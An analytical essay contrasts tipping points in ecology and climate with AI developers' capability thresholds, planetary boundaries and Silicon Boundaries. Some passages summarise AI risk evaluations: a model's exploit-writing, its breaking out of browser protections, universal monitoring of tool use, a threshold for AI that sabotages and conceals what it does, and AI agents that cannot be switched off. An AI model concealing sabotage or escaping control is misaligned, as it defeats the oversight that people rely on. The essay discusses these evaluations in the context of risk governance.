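A quantity can also change sharply because the curve that relates it to its input is steep. Suppose y = 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − 1))), where s is the input. As s rises from 0.9 to 1.1, y rises from 0.12 to 0.88. But no stable state disappears, and if s returns to 0.9, y returns to 0.12. Some jumps in AI test scores may be of this kind.

The variance of y still rises as s approaches 1. If s fluctuates randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, y fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.0035 at s = 0.8 and 0.05 at s = 1, because the curve is much steeper there. The variance is therefore about 200 times as large at s = 1, and it falls again beyond it. The autocorrelation of y barely changes, since y only reflects the fluctuations in s. If those fluctuations are independent over time, the autocorrelation stays at zero. An analyst who looked only at variance would wrongly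 conclude that a tipping point was approaching.

Feedback can also make a response steep, and then slowing down does occur. Abrams and colleagues describe feedback by its *loop gain* g, the factor by which a small change is multiplied each time it passes around the loop. If g is below 1, a sustained push of size 1 eventually produces a change of 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when g is 0.9. If g is above 1, the change keeps growing by itself.

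Each disturbance shrinks by the same factor g at every step, so the autocorrelation is g, and with fresh noise of strength σ at every step the variance is σ²/(1 − g²). As g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance increases from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ². The system becomes five times as responsive and recovers much more slowly, but it may never tip.

Abrams and colleagues reserve the term "tipping point" for changes that combine self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. They argue that smartphone adoption had feedback and lock-in but not a sharp enough threshold to qualify.

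### Signals before smooth changes, and collapses without signals

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, tested whether the signals are specific to folds. They used a model of vegetation V under grazing pressure c:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

The vegetation's response to grazing depends on K, the amount of vegetation that the land can support without grazing. At K = 10, rising grazing pressure leads to a fold and a collapse that is hard to reverse. At K = 5.2, the vegetation drops sharply but continuously. At K = 2, it declines gradually, with no bifurcation. The researchers simulated each case with the same sequence of noise at every level of grazing.

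Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply at K = 2. They rise there because the recovery rate in the equation falls, but only by half, from 1 without grazing to 0.5 at c = 1. It is back up to 0.7 at c ≈ 1.9, by which point the vegetation has declined from 2 to 0.5.

The signals also appeared before a transcritical bifurcation and before a *Hopf bifurcation*, at which a steady state gives way to lasting oscillations, such as predator-prey cycles. Kéfi and colleagues conclude that the indicators show that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, but not what kind of change is coming. They add that the state variable may help distinguish the two bifurcations, since it approaches zero before a transcritical bifurcation and shows fading oscillations before a Hopf bifurcation.

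The opposite error is to take the absence of a signal as evidence of safety. Hastings and Wysham (2010) argued in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* that many ecological systems have no smooth landscape of valleys, and so will not show the typical indicators. Boettiger and colleagues describe one of Hastings and Wysham's models, a food chain of three species that migrate between six patches of habitat. When the environment varies little, the populations fluctuate chaotically, never settling or repeating but staying within limits. A small increase in environmental variability wipes out the top predator, and neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes as that point approaches.

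Sometimes the signal even changes in the wrong direction. Boettiger and colleagues describe a simpler model in which prey with chaotic dynamics go extinct once predation passes a threshold. The variance in prey numbers falls instead of rising as predation nears that threshold.

A system can also slow down without the data showing it. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found that the common signals can be absent before a collapse in fairly simple ecological models, and traced this to the directions in which the system responds to disturbances. A population of several age groups, for instance, may recover slowly from one combination of changes and quickly from all others. If the noise rarely produces that combination, or the measured quantity hardly reflects it, the slow recovery does not appear in the data. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that a forecaster needs detailed knowledge of the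 approaching bifurcation, which is often available only after the collapse.

These examples come from models, so they show that collapses without warning signals are possible but not how common they are. They still show that a signal can appear when no tipping point is near, and that a system with no signal can still be unsafe.

### Telling the kinds apart

Researchers can't tell from a system's fluctuations alone what kind of change it can undergo. O'Brien and colleagues' criteria for a critical transition include positive feedback, several distinct states and hysteresis. They note that researchers can only infer such a transition from records, and need experiments or models to confirm it.

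Four tests do most of the work:

- **Recovery from a push.** Hold conditions constant, disturb the system slightly and time its return. Repeat this closer to the suspected threshold.
- **Two coexisting outcomes.** Start copies of the system from different states under identical conditions and see whether they end up in the same place. Dai and colleagues did this with yeast cultures of different densities.
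- **Dependence on history.** Change the conditions past the threshold and then reverse them. The reversal has to be slow, because any sluggish system lags behind a fast one and can appear to have hysteresis.
- **Dependence on rate.** Make the same total change in conditions at several speeds.

The table gives the results to expect from each kind of change.

| Kind of change | Recovery from a small push | Two coexisting outcomes | Dependence on history | Dependence on rate |
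|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | Slows towards zero | Yes, before the fold | Yes | Weak; it tips even when change is very slow |
| Jump caused by noise | Stays the same | Yes | Yes, if the new state is stable | None; it can tip under constant conditions |
| Change that is too fast | Stays the same when conditions are held constant | Often | Often | Strong; the same change made slowly does not tip it |
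| Switch at equal depth | Changes little | Yes, around the switch | Little if the switch is prompt, more if the old state lingers | Weak; fast change can delay the switch |
| Steep response | No recovery to measure, or slows without reaching zero | No | No | None, apart from a lag |

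## Capability thresholds as developers define them

Each of those tests needs something a researcher can disturb, or conditions they can raise and then lower. Whether a capability threshold involves either depends first on how developers define it. The evaluation organisation METR compares the safety policies of a dozen companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The three most developed frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

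### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Help means the difference between what these people could do with the model and without it.

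The upper threshold concerns new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits their development. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the user as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would let this team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists. The baseline is, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

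Whether a model meets this definition depends largely on facts outside the model. Without the 2023 baseline, "otherwise" would include whatever rival models were available, and a new model might count as adding little help no matter how dangerous it was. The definition sets no such baseline for the supply of specialists. If universities trained thousands more, expertise might stop being the main barrier, and a model could arguably stop meeting the definition without any change to its parameters.

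Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and found, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the upper one. These findings don't show how far Opus 5.5 is from the upper threshold, because the two thresholds concern different people with different needs. A model could help a novice a great deal by explaining what is already known and still add nothing for a team that lacks a specialist's judgement.

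### The Critical cyber threshold and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, while OpenAI's framework sets two levels for them, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can, without human guidance, produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in actual use. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's makers.) The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general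 goal. Both conditions depend on how strong the defences are, so the same model could fall short of the definition if defenders got much better.

The decision on Astra took about four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what OpenAI did in response. It required new monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, and its strict security rules kept many Astra workloads paused in mid-August. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

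On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, and said that more evidence and further tests had made the finding firmer. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because material from the test might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

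The expert-led attacks are the strongest part of this evidence, because the threshold is about unknown flaws and ExploitBench tests known ones. But the attacks covered only one browser and one operating system, and the definition requires "many" systems without giving a number, so OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence was enough. That judgement looks reasonable, but it is different from locating a critical value, which is what the yeast researchers did.

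The finding determined what OpenAI had to do before releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the stored model, tighter isolation, universal monitoring and an alignment evaluation that Astra-based models had to pass before internal use.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers, in principle, any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now the company evaluates only AI research. It would consider the threshold met if it found either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or that there was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably came from automating the research.

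Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if progress is at least twice as fast as it would expect, and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods in a year, a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, they would make two years' progress in one, a gain of about 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

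This is the only one of these definitions that involves feedback. In the simple feedback loop described earlier, a loop gain of 0.5 doubles the effect of a push, but growth fails to settle only when the gain reaches 1. The rate of progress could therefore double and then hold steady. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that constant or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic intends the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that this has been difficult to define in practice.

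With this threshold, Anthropic is trying to identify a change that may actually occur in the dynamics of AI progress. But the feedback in the definition pushes progress further from its old pace, and the definition includes nothing that would bring it back. Early-warning theory requires a normal pace to which AI progress returns after a disturbance, and returns more slowly as automation grows. Anthropic's baseline is a record of past speeds, and progress need not return to those speeds after a disturbance. Establishing whether the feedback loop exists at all requires measuring how much AI speeds up research.

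### Who decides, and what happens in doubt

At Anthropic, experts draft a Risk Report that discusses whether the company believes it has crossed each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a board committee may oversee decisions at each stage of development.

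| Threshold | What is judged | Comparison | Response to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Help with making and using a weapon | A person with basic technical training | Keep existing protections in place and argue that they are enough |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replacement of rare expertise | A funded team without a top specialist | Make a case in a Risk Report |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Unaided attacks on hardened systems | Current defences | Apply the strictest safeguards before the finding is certain |
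| Anthropic, AI research | Replacement of staff, or the pace of progress | The company's own researchers, or past progress | Make a case in a Risk Report |

Anthropic has changed how it handles uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed it to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Its current policy does not specify in advance which tests will show that a model has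 crossed a threshold, because Anthropic says it can't yet do so in detail.

Google DeepMind responded to a similar problem by adding more thresholds. Its framework defines a *critical capability level* as one that calls for the most rigorous safeguards, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes sharpening those definitions in September 2025. An April 2026 update to the same post introduced *tracked capability levels* in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these trigger a proportionate response once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. A company can add an intermediate level whenever that would be useful, just as a water authority could set two nutrient limits for a lake, whereas an ecologist can't add a second fold to the lake's dynamics.

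### Stability and recovery in the wording

Anthropic's policy uses the language of dynamical systems to describe the outside world, not the model's capabilities. It lists "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as an example of catastrophic risk. It also has a threshold for systems that could carry out sabotage leading "irreversibly" to higher odds of a later catastrophe. "Irreversibly" refers to the damage, and the definition leaves open whether the model's own abilities would be hard to reverse.

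The sabotage threshold is also the clearest case of a threshold that a model can cross without changing. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with some capacity to act independently and conceal what they do. Anthropic calls the entries in its table "capability or usage" thresholds. A company could move a model over this threshold by giving it more permissions, and back under it by removing them.

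These definitions require an evaluator to judge how much a model can do, for whom, and with what result. None of them refers to recovery after a disturbance or requires the evaluator to test for it by disturbing the model.

### How the lines have moved

Anthropic's changelog records several changes to its capability thresholds. Its early policy had one for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. In October 2024 the company downgraded this to a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first considered called for stronger safeguards. In the same update it added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it split the research threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress, and added a weapons threshold based on whether a model could help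 moderately resourced state programmes.

The 2026 revisions were more about what the thresholds meant. The February text of Anthropic's AI research threshold could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified progress. In May it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and in July it revised the AI research threshold again.

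Scientists revise their estimates of tipping points too, so revision alone doesn't prove that a threshold is chosen. The reasons for the changes are more informative. Scientists improve their estimate of a lake's tipping point by learning more about the lake, whereas Anthropic changed the replication and weapons thresholds because it had reconsidered which abilities would cause which harms. Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mark natural boundaries. The July revision is a partial exception, since Anthropic was trying to describe a real change in dynamics more accurately.

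Outside critics have used the same terms to argue about where thresholds are placed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and points out that AI might massively help human attackers before it automates their work. It also says the Critical threshold sounds "extremely high". OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it in September 2026, so a threshold that had seemed remote to an informed reader was within a few model generations.

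OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of threshold, according to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна (*OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*). It wants leading developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they cross each successive threshold, and suggests tracking progress partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A developer can compute perplexity directly from a model's predictions, unlike how much the model helps a novice. OpenAI also wants the limits reviewed regularly as safety methods, cyber defences and human abilities improve, so the same perplexity might be acceptable in one year and not in another.

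### Moving a line by a tenth

If Anthropic raised its acceleration threshold from 2 times the normal rate of progress to 2.2, the required yearly gain in its own example would rise from 81-fold to about 126-fold. If the actual gain were 100-fold and the other conditions held, the company would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, even though its models would be the same in both cases.

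Crossing the threshold would change the company's obligations, which may matter a great deal for safety. Anthropic counts a model above the threshold as "highly capable" and must seek external review of any Risk Report on that model that it publishes with significant redactions. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

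The fold in dx/dt = μ − x² lies at μ = 0, and a researcher could not move it in the same way by announcing that it lies at 0.1. At μ = 0.05, the system would still settle at about 0.22 and recover from small disturbances at a rate of 0.45. To move the fold to 0.1, the researcher would have to change the system, for instance to dx/dt = μ − 0.1 − x². At μ = 0.05, this new system has no resting value, and if x starts at 0.22, it falls without limit within about 11 time units. Someone who knew neither equation could tell the two systems apart by watching how x changes.

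Developers choose where a capability threshold lies, so people can't be mistaken about its location in the way they can be about the location of a fold in a dynamical system. Developers can still be wrong about whether a model has passed the threshold, or unwise to have put it there.

### A sharp change outside the model

The thought experiment leaves one serious objection open. Developers chose these thresholds deliberately, and may have placed them where a model's effects on the world change sharply. If a weapon takes many steps to build, a model that helps with most of them may add little danger, while one that gets a novice through all of them adds a lot. Moving the threshold slightly might not change the model, but the threshold could still mark a real discontinuity in what people can do.

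Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of finishing is then p¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 0.9 and 60% when p is 0.95. A moderate improvement at each step takes a novice from almost certain failure to a real chance of success. Real steps aren't independent, but any task with many necessary steps will behave somewhat like this, which is a good reason to set a threshold for the whole chain and not for one step.

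The curve is still a steep response, not a fold. Each value of p gives one chance of success, whether p has been rising or falling. If the developer withdrew the model and the novices kept nothing they had learned or made, their chance would go back down the same curve. The curve also gets steeper all the way to p = 1, so it has no special point at which to set the threshold, and someone still has to decide whether an 11% chance is too much.

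A stronger version of the objection is that the outside world has its own tipping point, and software security is a plausible place to look for one. Suppose attackers find a fixed number of new flaws each week, and defenders with a backlog of B flaws repair 10B/(B + 10) a week, a rate that approaches but never reaches 10 as the backlog grows. If attackers find 5 flaws a week, the backlog settles at 10, and a small disturbance fades in about 4 weeks. If they find 9 a week, it settles at 90, and a small disturbance takes about 100 weeks to fade. At 10 a week, the backlog keeps growing. The numbers are invented, but the system has a stable state, a restoring force and a critical value, and it recovers more slowly as the discovery rate nears that value.

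An early-warning signal would make sense here, and would appear in the records of unrepaired flaws. A developer's test scores wouldn't show it, because the critical value depends on how fast defenders work and how many attackers have access to a capable model, as well as on what the model can do. OpenAI's Critical definition includes well-defended targets but not the speed of repair. OpenAI found that Astra met this definition before releasing the model, so outside attackers could not yet have used it to add to anyone's backlog of unrepaired flaws.

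## Chosen boundaries and tipping points

A developer who wanted to set a capability threshold just short of a tipping point in the outside world would face a problem that Earth scientists have worked on since 2009. They suspect that parts of the climate and the living world can tip, but they don't know exactly at what point, and governments need numbers anyway. Their solution is the *planetary boundaries* framework. Its critics and defenders have argued for years about how the boundaries relate to tipping points, and much of that argument also applies to AI.

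### How a planetary boundary is set

In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) chose nine processes that help regulate the state of the planet, including climate, land use and the loss of species. They wanted to keep Earth in conditions like those of the Holocene, the roughly 10,000 years since the last ice age, in which farming and complex societies developed. For seven of the processes, they proposed a limit on a measurable quantity, which they call a *control variable*.

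"Planetary Boundaries: Exploring the Safe Operating Space for Humanity" distinguishes thresholds from boundaries. A threshold is an intrinsic feature of a system and doesn't depend on people's preferences. A boundary is a "human-determined" value of the control variable, set at a safe distance from a global threshold or, where none is known, from a level that researchers judge dangerous. What counts as a safe distance depends on how much risk people will accept, how well societies could cope, and how long the variable can overshoot before the system tips.

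A control variable in this framework isn't always a control parameter in the sense of early-warning theory. Carbon dioxide concentration is a control parameter because it drives warming, but the extinction rate measures damage that is already happening. Rockström and colleagues describe their choice of variables as pragmatic, since they needed quantities with reliable data.

They didn't know exactly where the thresholds lay, so they estimated a *zone of uncertainty* for each process and put the boundary at its lower, more cautious end. For carbon dioxide the zone ran from 350 to 550 parts per million (ppm), so the boundary was 350 ppm. They hoped to avoid changes such as the loss of polar ice sheets and a weakening of the natural processes that absorb carbon.

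By the 2023 update, *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues), the zone had narrowed to 350–450 ppm, or roughly 1 to 2 °C of warming, but the boundary was still 350. If the boundary had been set at the middle of the zone, it would have dropped from 450 to 400. Richardson and colleagues renamed the zone the "zone of increasing risk" because it reflects more than scientific uncertainty. They also write that the boundaries do not mark or predict single threshold shifts in the state of the Earth.

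Land use has no known threshold at continental or global scale. Rockström and colleagues still set a boundary for it, with crops covering no more than 15% of ice-free land. They reasoned that a steady loss of functions such as carbon storage could make tipping more likely elsewhere, for instance in the climate, and could tip many individual lakes, forests and savannahs.

Later versions of the framework measure the remaining forest instead, because forests have the strongest influence on the climate of any land cover. According to *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries*, the boundary was 75% of the original forest cover, and 62% remained. Researchers can replace the variable only because the boundary is a tool for limiting damage, whereas Dai and colleagues could not have replaced the dilution factor with another quantity and kept the same fold in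 their yeast.

Even the carbon dioxide figure is less exact than it looks, because each boundary's position assumes that no other boundary has been crossed. When Rockström and colleagues published the framework, they estimated that three had already been crossed, and Richardson and colleagues later put the number at six.

### Do the thresholds show up in data?

In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) looked for ecological thresholds in 36 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier studies. Together these contained 4,601 measured effects from experiments. Each experiment compared an ecosystem under some pressure, such as warming or fertiliser, with a similar ecosystem without it.

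If thresholds are common, weak pressures should leave almost every ecosystem near its normal state and strong pressures should tip almost all of them. At intermediate pressures, some would tip and others would not, so the results should spread out and might fall into two groups. The researchers tested each meta-analysis for these patterns.

In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. In eight, the spread of the responses changed significantly, but in three of those it grew only at the strongest pressures, and in two it shrank. The remaining three fit a threshold. They were the effects of land-use change on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on microbial respiration. None of the 36 showed two separate groups of responses.

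Hillebrand and colleagues say this result doesn't show that ecosystems rarely tip. They also ran their tests on simulated data that contained thresholds. The tests found the thresholds when the data were clean, but even moderate noise made the test for two groups almost useless. Pooling can also hide thresholds, because different ecosystems may tip at different pressures. The study shows that a manager with data like these usually couldn't work out where a threshold lies, much as O'Brien and colleagues found with lakes.

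Hillebrand and colleagues conclude that "safe operating spaces" are unlikely to be quantifiable, but this follows only if a safe limit must be derived from a threshold. People can also base a limit on how much damage they will accept. Pooled experiments could help them do so by showing how much damage a given pressure usually causes.

Hillebrand's warning about policy is more persuasive. In the idw press release *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), he says that people who wait for clear tipping points may overlook small, gradual changes. These add up to a *shifting baseline*, in which each generation accepts a more damaged ecosystem as healthy.

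### The quarrel over biodiversity

The planetary boundary for biodiversity is fewer than ten extinctions per million species per year. Richardson and colleagues estimate the current rate at more than 100. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) criticize this boundary on several grounds in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*.

Montoya and colleagues object first that nobody has explained why an extinction rate should have a tipping point. When Polynesians settled Hawaii about 1,500 years ago, they eliminated so many species that the global extinction rate for that decade would have been exceptional. Montoya and colleagues ask why losing species found only on a few islands would make ecosystems collapse worldwide.

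They also argue that the framework's creators had moved from claims about catastrophe to saying that not every process has a single global threshold. In their view this makes the boundary arbitrary, because it no longer matters whether change is sudden or gradual. And they see a moral hazard, because people who believe a certain amount of damage is safe may feel free to do more if the planet isn't visibly collapsing.

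Rockström, Richardson and Steffen, three of the framework's creators, replied in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017) that they had never claimed a global tipping point for biodiversity. They quoted the statement in their 2015 update that a boundary is "not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". Even where there is good evidence of a threshold, they do not set the boundary at the threshold's estimated position. On moral hazard, they replied that a society that has returned to the safe side of a boundary has to keep up the practices that brought it there.

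Montoya and colleagues wrote in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* that they still struggled to understand how tipping points, boundaries, safe operating spaces and resilience differ.

The definitions support the framework's creators, since the 2009 paper distinguishes boundaries from thresholds and says that some processes have no known global threshold. But the critics' confusion is understandable, because the paper's abstract justifies the boundaries by the risk of crossing thresholds that trigger abrupt change. A reader who stopped there could easily mistake each boundary for a threshold.

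Both sides also accept chosen boundaries. Montoya and colleagues praise the international targets of protecting 17% of land and 10% of the ocean, which no one derived from a tipping point. They like these targets because officials can measure whether they have met them. Rockström and colleagues point out that the targets are set in almost the same way as a planetary boundary. It is harder to tell whether a limit on the extinction rate has been met, and Richardson and colleagues concede that the rate is hard to apply in practice.

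The Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries*, a review by a US think tank, also argues that science alone cannot set limits for the six processes it counts as having no global threshold, because changing them brings benefits as well as harms. Synthetic fertiliser pollutes, for example, but it also increases food production. Rockström and colleagues had already written that setting a boundary involves value judgements, so they disagree with the institute less about this than about whether global limits are useful.

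### The 1.5 °C limit

The 2015 Paris Agreement commits countries to hold global warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, write that governments set these limits largely because of evidence about economic harm and the need to protect vulnerable people. Concern about tipping arguably contributed, but the limits are policy benchmarks for reducing cumulative harm, and the climate has no known threshold at exactly either temperature.

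The best-known estimates of climate tipping points are far less precise than the targets. Kopp and colleagues cite a review that estimated, with low confidence, that the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation would collapse somewhere between 1.4 and 8 °C of warming. According to Kopp and colleagues, the review found nothing physically special about 1.5 °C, although that temperature is in its title. It concluded that the world may already have passed the tipping points of five processes and that the danger grows with further warming.

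In some climate models, the ocean circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions. If the real ocean behaves like this, no single level of warming separates safety from collapse.

Many people confuse chosen boundaries with tipping points. Interviews and surveys suggest that this confusion was common among participants in the 2017 climate negotiations. Kopp and colleagues think it could lead governments to take risky emergency measures to stop warming at 1.49 °C, or cause people to despair once warming passes 1.5 °C. If nothing dramatic happens at that point, scientists may also lose credibility.

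Kopp and colleagues would use the phrase "tipping point" much less. They recommend that researchers say separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying, because a change often has some of these properties without the others. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-amplifying, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues gave the retreat of Arctic sea ice as an example of a threshold. According to Kopp and colleagues, summer sea ice declines in proportion to the warming influence, and scientists no longer generally regard its loss as a tipping point.

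Abrams and colleagues also think that people overuse the phrase "tipping point", but they would keep it for changes that have feedback, a threshold and persistence. Their figures support Kopp and colleagues about the sea ice. They report that 1 °C of Arctic warming melts enough ice to add another 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming. With that loop gain of 0.3 to 0.5, an initial 1 °C of warming would grow to between 1.4 and 2 °C and then stop.

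Abrams and colleagues add that a real threshold is rarely a single number. Whether the Amazon rainforest survives depends on at least temperature, rainfall, the severity of the dry season and the extent of deforestation, so it can withstand less warming as people cut down more trees. A temperature limit would be a simplification even if everyone agreed that the forest could tip.

### Silicon Boundaries

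In March 2026 the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, a research organisation, applied the idea of planetary boundaries to AI. Thomä and Caldecott, who direct the programme, define *Silicon Boundaries* as thresholds at which the benefits of AI and related technologies "are outweighed by their contributions to societal instability". The boundaries cover social media and other digital services as well as AI.

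The first report from the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* programme mentions more than thirty boundaries in nine categories, such as political stability and mental health. The programme's page now lists 45. The report set no numerical values for the boundaries, and their definitions and thresholds were still "under preparation". The safety and security category includes AI-enabled cyberattacks and capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons, so it overlaps with developers' capability thresholds.

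Thomä and Caldecott say that crossing these boundaries can trigger "irreversible tipping points". Their definition doesn't imply this, because harms can come to exceed benefits without a tipping point. Suppose x units of AI use bring a benefit of 10x and cause harm of x². Harm begins with the first unit. Beyond x = 5, each further unit does more harm than good, and beyond x = 10 the total harm exceeds the total benefit. Both curves are smooth, and society does not change suddenly at any of these points.

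The programme's page describes a boundary both as the point where AI "begins to erode" something society needs and as the point where costs start to outweigh benefits. In the example, erosion begins at zero, while costs start to outweigh benefits at 5 for the next unit and at 10 in total. A government applying the definition would have to choose one of these three points.

The evidence for tipping is thin so far. The report lists loneliness as a possible impact of a "Silicon Tipping Point" and says it raises the risk of death by 26%, about as much as smoking 15 cigarettes a day. That is a serious harm, but the figure doesn't show whether loneliness would suddenly spread by itself or persist after people changed their habits. A note in the report says tipping dynamics in several of its categories are still "under analysis".

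The report's most concrete example of irreversibility is AI agents that run on decentralised systems such as blockchains, where no one can switch them off from a single point. Society could lose the ability to undo such a deployment. That would meet the persistence criterion in Abrams and colleagues' definition of a tipping point, but the definition also requires feedback and a threshold.

In Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä contrasts AI with the climate, which he says has "relatively clear physical thresholds", such as 1.5 °C, 2 °C and the point where ice sheets lose their stability. He adds that physics "does not negotiate". Only the last of these examples is a physical threshold, and researchers are very uncertain about where the thresholds for ice sheets lie. Governments negotiated the limits of 1.5 and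 2 °C, and Kopp and colleagues warn against treating them as physical thresholds.

A diagram in the report also gives 1.5 °C as the planetary boundary for carbon. Richardson and colleagues keep that boundary at 350 ppm, or about 1 °C. They consider 1.5 °C too risky because it could trigger large, irreversible changes.

According to Thomä, the crucial difference from planetary boundaries is that Silicon Boundaries "are not fixed". Better regulation, training and institutions can let a society absorb more AI, and weaker ones let it absorb less. In the numerical example, safeguards that halved the harm would move the crossing points from 5 and 10 to 10 and 20. But having movable boundaries doesn't set AI apart from the climate, since planetary boundaries also depend on how well societies can cope. Nor does it show whether a tipping point lies behind the boundary, because deforestation can move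 the Amazon's tipping point just as a government can change a limit it has chosen.

### Three kinds of line

These cases suggest sorting lines by what determines their position.

| Kind of line | Example | What can move it | What slowing recovery would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping point | The yeast's collapse at a dilution factor of about 1,600 | A change in the system | The tipping point may be near |
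| Boundary chosen with an eye to a tipping point | 350 ppm of carbon dioxide | New evidence about the tipping point, or a different view of acceptable risk | The tipping point may be near, whichever side of the boundary the system is on |
| Boundary chosen on grounds of harm alone | Protecting 17% of land | A new estimate of the harm, or a different view of acceptable harm | Nothing about the boundary |

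Some limits are hard to classify as chosen boundaries or tipping points. The 1.5 °C limit rests mainly on harm but partly on concern about tipping points, and the land-use boundary has no global threshold of its own but helps prevent other processes from crossing theirs. The reasons people would accept for moving a limit are a better guide to its type than its name. If new evidence that ice sheets are more stable than scientists had thought would justify raising a limit, the limit depends at least partly on a tipping point.

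### Where capability thresholds belong

Developers appear to have chosen the boundaries for weapons and cyberattacks based on harm alone. They define these thresholds by who could do what with a model and how much damage might follow, and Anthropic has revised its own for the same kinds of reasons.

Developers' threshold definitions also include nothing like the zone of uncertainty for carbon dioxide, the range in which scientists think a critical value lies. Scientists can measure the concentration of carbon dioxide very precisely but don't know where the climate would tip, whereas developers know where their thresholds lie but often don't know whether a model has reached them, as with Astra in August 2026.

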